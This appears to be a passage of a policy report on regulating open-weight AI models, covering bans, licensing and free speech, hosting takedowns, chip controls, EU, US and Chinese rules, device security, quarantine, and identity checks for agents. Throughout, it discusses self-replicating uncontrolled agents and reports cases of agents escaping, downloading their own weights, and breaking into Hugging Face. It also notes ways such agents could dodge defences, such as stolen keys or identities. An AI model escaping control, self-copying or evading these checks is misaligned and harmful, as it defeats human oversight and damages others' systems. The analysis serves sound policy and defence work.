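Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The simplest version would forbid businesses from using certain models, such as those from China. Officials could enforce this fairly well against cloud companies and government suppliers, but they would have more trouble with a firm that runs a model on its own machines, because outsiders may not be able to tell.

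A ban would also have to define when an altered model becomes a different one. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen and renames it, investigators might still recognise the weights, but a new model trained on Qwen's answers may share no weights with Qwen.

Brookings warns that a ban on Chinese models would reduce American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. A ban might still make sense if officials feared hidden flaws in the models or dependence on Chinese suppliers. But Amodei has pointed out that criminals would ignore it. An uncontrolled agent would too, though it might find slightly fewer machines with the model already installed.

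### Licences and free speech

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before they publish a model, so officials could act while the developer still has the only copy. A country could feasibly enforce this within its borders because few companies can afford to train a leading model.

In the United States, however, requiring a licence to publish could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops a publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher later. Whether that protection covers model weights depends partly on whether they count as speech.

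The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. An essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, argues that the panel's reasoning doesn't extend to model weights, because they serve only as instructions for a machine.

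That is mostly right about why people download weights, but researchers also study and alter weights to learn how models work, and share the altered versions with their findings. A court might therefore treat weights as partly speech and still allow restrictions on them. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs, had some protection as speech. But it upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post the program, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

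If weights are speech, courts might strike down a ban on downloading Chinese models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The main American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech has argued that this exemption covers Fable.

Vagle (2026) concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are protected speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. This would mean clear standards for refusal, quick decisions, and a right to go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal. Research papers are protected speech whatever the status of weights, so officials would also need to avoid suppressing a paper to control the model it describes.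 The June letter would be a poor template because Commerce sent it privately and, according to Harvard Law Review, didn't explain which military or intelligence uses the models made possible.

These safeguards could reduce the risk of a government using licences to favour certain companies or opinions. They would also slow the process, and the developer could publish if a court eventually overruled the government.

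### Hosting sites

Governments could instead require sites such as Hugging Face to remove dangerous models. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss altered versions. To catch those, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test what each upload can do, which would be expensive across thousands of variants.

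The court order against DeCSS didn't get rid of the program, because other sites kept copies and people printed the code on T-shirts. Hosting rules would work better against the largest models, since few volunteers will store and share a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Smaller models would be harder to restrict, because a model like Qwen3.6-27B fits on a cheap memory stick.

Hosting rules could also slow an uncontrolled agent a little. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded their weights. If an agent couldn't do that, each copy would have to send the weights to the next machine itself, which might take longer and be easier to notice. The agent would also have more trouble replacing its model with a better one. The rules wouldn't stop copies that already had the weights.

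### Chips

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because few companies can make them, nobody can copy them like a file, and both training and running a large model require many of them.

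The evidence on how well chip controls work is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power but didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models, because developers also improve models through better algorithms. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and think the controls may even have pushed China to build cheaper, open models. But a narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls failed, since it might have narrowed faster without them. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, reasonably concludes that such controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI.

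Even a successful chip policy would do little about small models, which need few chips or no advanced ones. It would mainly delay the next large model and make existing large models harder to run in countries short of hardware. An uncontrolled agent would look for chips already installed in any country.

### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on open models, and it gives them only a limited exemption. A developer qualifies by releasing the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and by publishing the weights and information about the architecture and use. The developer then doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

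The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, test the model against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. European Commission guidance also excludes licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement, so Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption in any case.

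On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is nearly useless for open weights. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that existing rules weren't equipped for models that nobody can recall. European officials can put real pressure on a foreign developer that sells services in Europe, but very little on one that posts a model's weights online and has no business there.

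### From support to testing in the United States

American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule left out models whose weights were public, so it protected the models that were already hardest to obtain. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. In July its AI Action Plan encouraged open models, which the administration hoped would become standard worldwide, and left release decisions to developers.

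An executive order of 2 June 2026 then set up a voluntary system in which the government can review a model's cyber abilities for 30 days before release, with a detailed framework due by 1 August. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in August, agrees with industry that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues against exempting open models from the review. The argument is persuasive because a review before release is the last chance to act on an open model, whereas the developer of a closed model can repair it afterwards. But developers can release a model without the review, and Chinese developers have no obvious reason to take part.

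Federal proposals include the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, a Senate draft and a draft bill from Anthropic. A law requiring a way to shut models down would be practical for closed models, since the developer or its cloud company can cut the power. For an open model, the law would have to bind everyone who runs a copy. Honest companies could comply, but a person who wanted to release a worm would leave the switch out. Congress could much more easily hold developers responsible for what they do before publication than for what happens to the copies afterwards.

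### China's draft controls

China's government has promoted open models more strongly than any other. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees this as a commercial and political strategy in which China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and gains from other countries' dependence. Users depend less on an open model's developer than on the provider of a closed service, because they can keep the model and move it to another host, but they may still rely on Chinese companies for the next version.

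China regulates AI models at home even when they are open. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before release is compatible with a fast-moving industry. But the process binds companies that offer services in China, not foreigners who have downloaded the weights.

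On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the proposed training threshold but twice the European one. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

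The draft would also ban some exports outright, including AI with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping from isolated environments and self-replicating (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). It is striking that the Chinese government proposed a threshold for self-replication when Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from such thresholds.

It is unclear how much this would restrict open release. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which let an export go ahead once the company has registered it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still expects the draft to add to uncertainty in the industry. Moonshot published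 K3.1 Pro in November, a month after the announcement. That could mean that officials don't intend to stop such releases, or that Moonshot wanted to publish before the rules became final.

MiniMax's M4 would be a better test of the draft ban, since it reportedly escaped and attacked the company's own systems, which is close to what the draft would prohibit. Officials would show that the ban has some force if they applied the draft's standard and examined the public version with its safeguards removed, but the ban might be mostly a formality if they accepted MiniMax's word that it had reduced the model's dangerous abilities.

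### Restriction across borders

A country can do little about the best open model unless its own companies make it. If the United States had forbidden all American open releases in 2026, the best open model would still have been K3.1 Pro. If China had forbidden Chinese ones, people could still have downloaded Amazon's Ergo, so open models would have fallen at most 84 days further behind closed ones, by Raschka's count in December. A longer delay would require action by both governments and by everyone else who could train a comparable model.

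An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of openness, and would do little to stop domestic misuse. It favors decisions about individual models instead. Those would leave most open models unrestricted, but two governments would still have to reach the same decision about the dangerous ones, and each would suspect the other of keeping a useful weapon for itself.

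If the United States and China agreed to withhold, say, models that can reliably build working exploits, researchers could test whether the agreement worked by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. If it worked, the lag should grow for building exploits but not for general ability. For example, if the general lag stayed at about four months after the agreement while the cyber lag rose from six or seven months to 18, the agreement would be the most likely explanation. If both lags grew together, the cause might be something else, such as a shortage of chips or companies deciding that free models don't pay.

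The researchers would have to fine-tune each model before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and search beyond the main hosting sites. A single leak, like that of the first Llama, would end the restriction for that model.

### Safer devices and quarantine

Defensive measures reduce the number of machines an agent can enter or shorten the time it can stay on them. They don't depend on who made the agent's model or whether its weights are public.

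The simplest defence is to stop companies from selling devices that accept commands from strangers. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected products since 2024, and the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, including security updates, apply from December 2027. These laws bind manufacturers, importers and shops, so officials can enforce them at the border even when the factory is abroad. They don't secure devices people already own. If insecure devices last five years on average and drop out of use at a constant proportional rate, 67% would still be running two years after the last one was sold.

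Internet providers can quarantine customers with infected devices, which removes running copies of an agent. No restriction on release can do that. Quarantine worked well against Mirai, but it relies on the provider correctly identifying the infected customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million customers had an infected device, and its detector caught 95% of them but also flagged 1% of everyone else, the provider would cut off 950 infected households and 9,990 healthy ones. For nine out of ten quarantines to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. This may be hard if many people lawfully run open models at home and an agent's traffic looks much like theirs.

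Making devices safer and removing copies faster can together stop the spread even if neither measure is perfect, because their effects multiply. In the fastest case on household devices, each copy of Qwen made 0.59 new copies a day and owners removed 18% of copies a day, so each copy made an average of 3.3 new copies before it was removed. If safer devices halved the copying rate, the average would fall to 1.6 and the population would still grow. Doubling the removal rate would have the same effect. Doing both would lower the average to 0.8, and the population would die out.

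This arithmetic holds only where both measures apply. An agent could last on the networks of providers that do nothing, in countries with no rules for devices. Quarantine also wouldn't help much against an agent that spread between data-centre machines in under an hour, because the provider would act too slowly.

### Identity checks and identifiers

An agent that can't break into a machine might rent one. Cloud companies could make this harder by checking who their customers are, as banks do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers have paid too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Checking cloud customers would leave models open, because people could still download them without being checked.

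In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. The rule never took effect, and it would have had gaps as a defence against self-copying. An agent could use a stolen American identity, and reports on large training runs would miss an agent that only ran an existing model. Renting the two H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs would look like an ordinary purchase by a small business. To catch such an agent, companies would have to check nearly everyone who rents a capable chip, including customers with good reasons for privacy.

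Identity checks would probably still help. In 2025, Black and colleagues found that leading models struggled to pass them. A check also gives investigators a name and a payment record, and lets a company close all of one customer's accounts at once. But a human accomplice can pass the check for the agent, criminals sell stolen identities, and a check doesn't apply to hijacked machines. An agent could also move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Even a leading company may know little about its customers, as Anthropic found in June when it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans.

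Agents could carry identifiers. In one design, the person or company that runs an agent registers with a trusted body and receives a secret digital key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and a website checks the signature to find out who is responsible. If the agent causes trouble, the trusted body cancels the key. This would help website owners deal with careless operators and let them give well-behaved agents more access than anonymous ones.

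An uncontrolled agent has no reason to sign its requests honestly. It could steal a key or pose as a person. Websites could refuse all unsigned traffic, but then every human visitor would need an identifier too. That would be too great a burden for most websites, though a bank or cloud company might accept it.

Identifiers would be more reliable if the operator's network added them, because an agent couldn't choose to leave them out. Hugging Face spent days in July 2026 without knowing whose agents had broken in. If OpenAI's network had added an identifier to everything that left its test machines, Hugging Face could have contacted the company at once, unless the agents had found a way around this. A person who deliberately released an open model on rented machines would not add an identifier.
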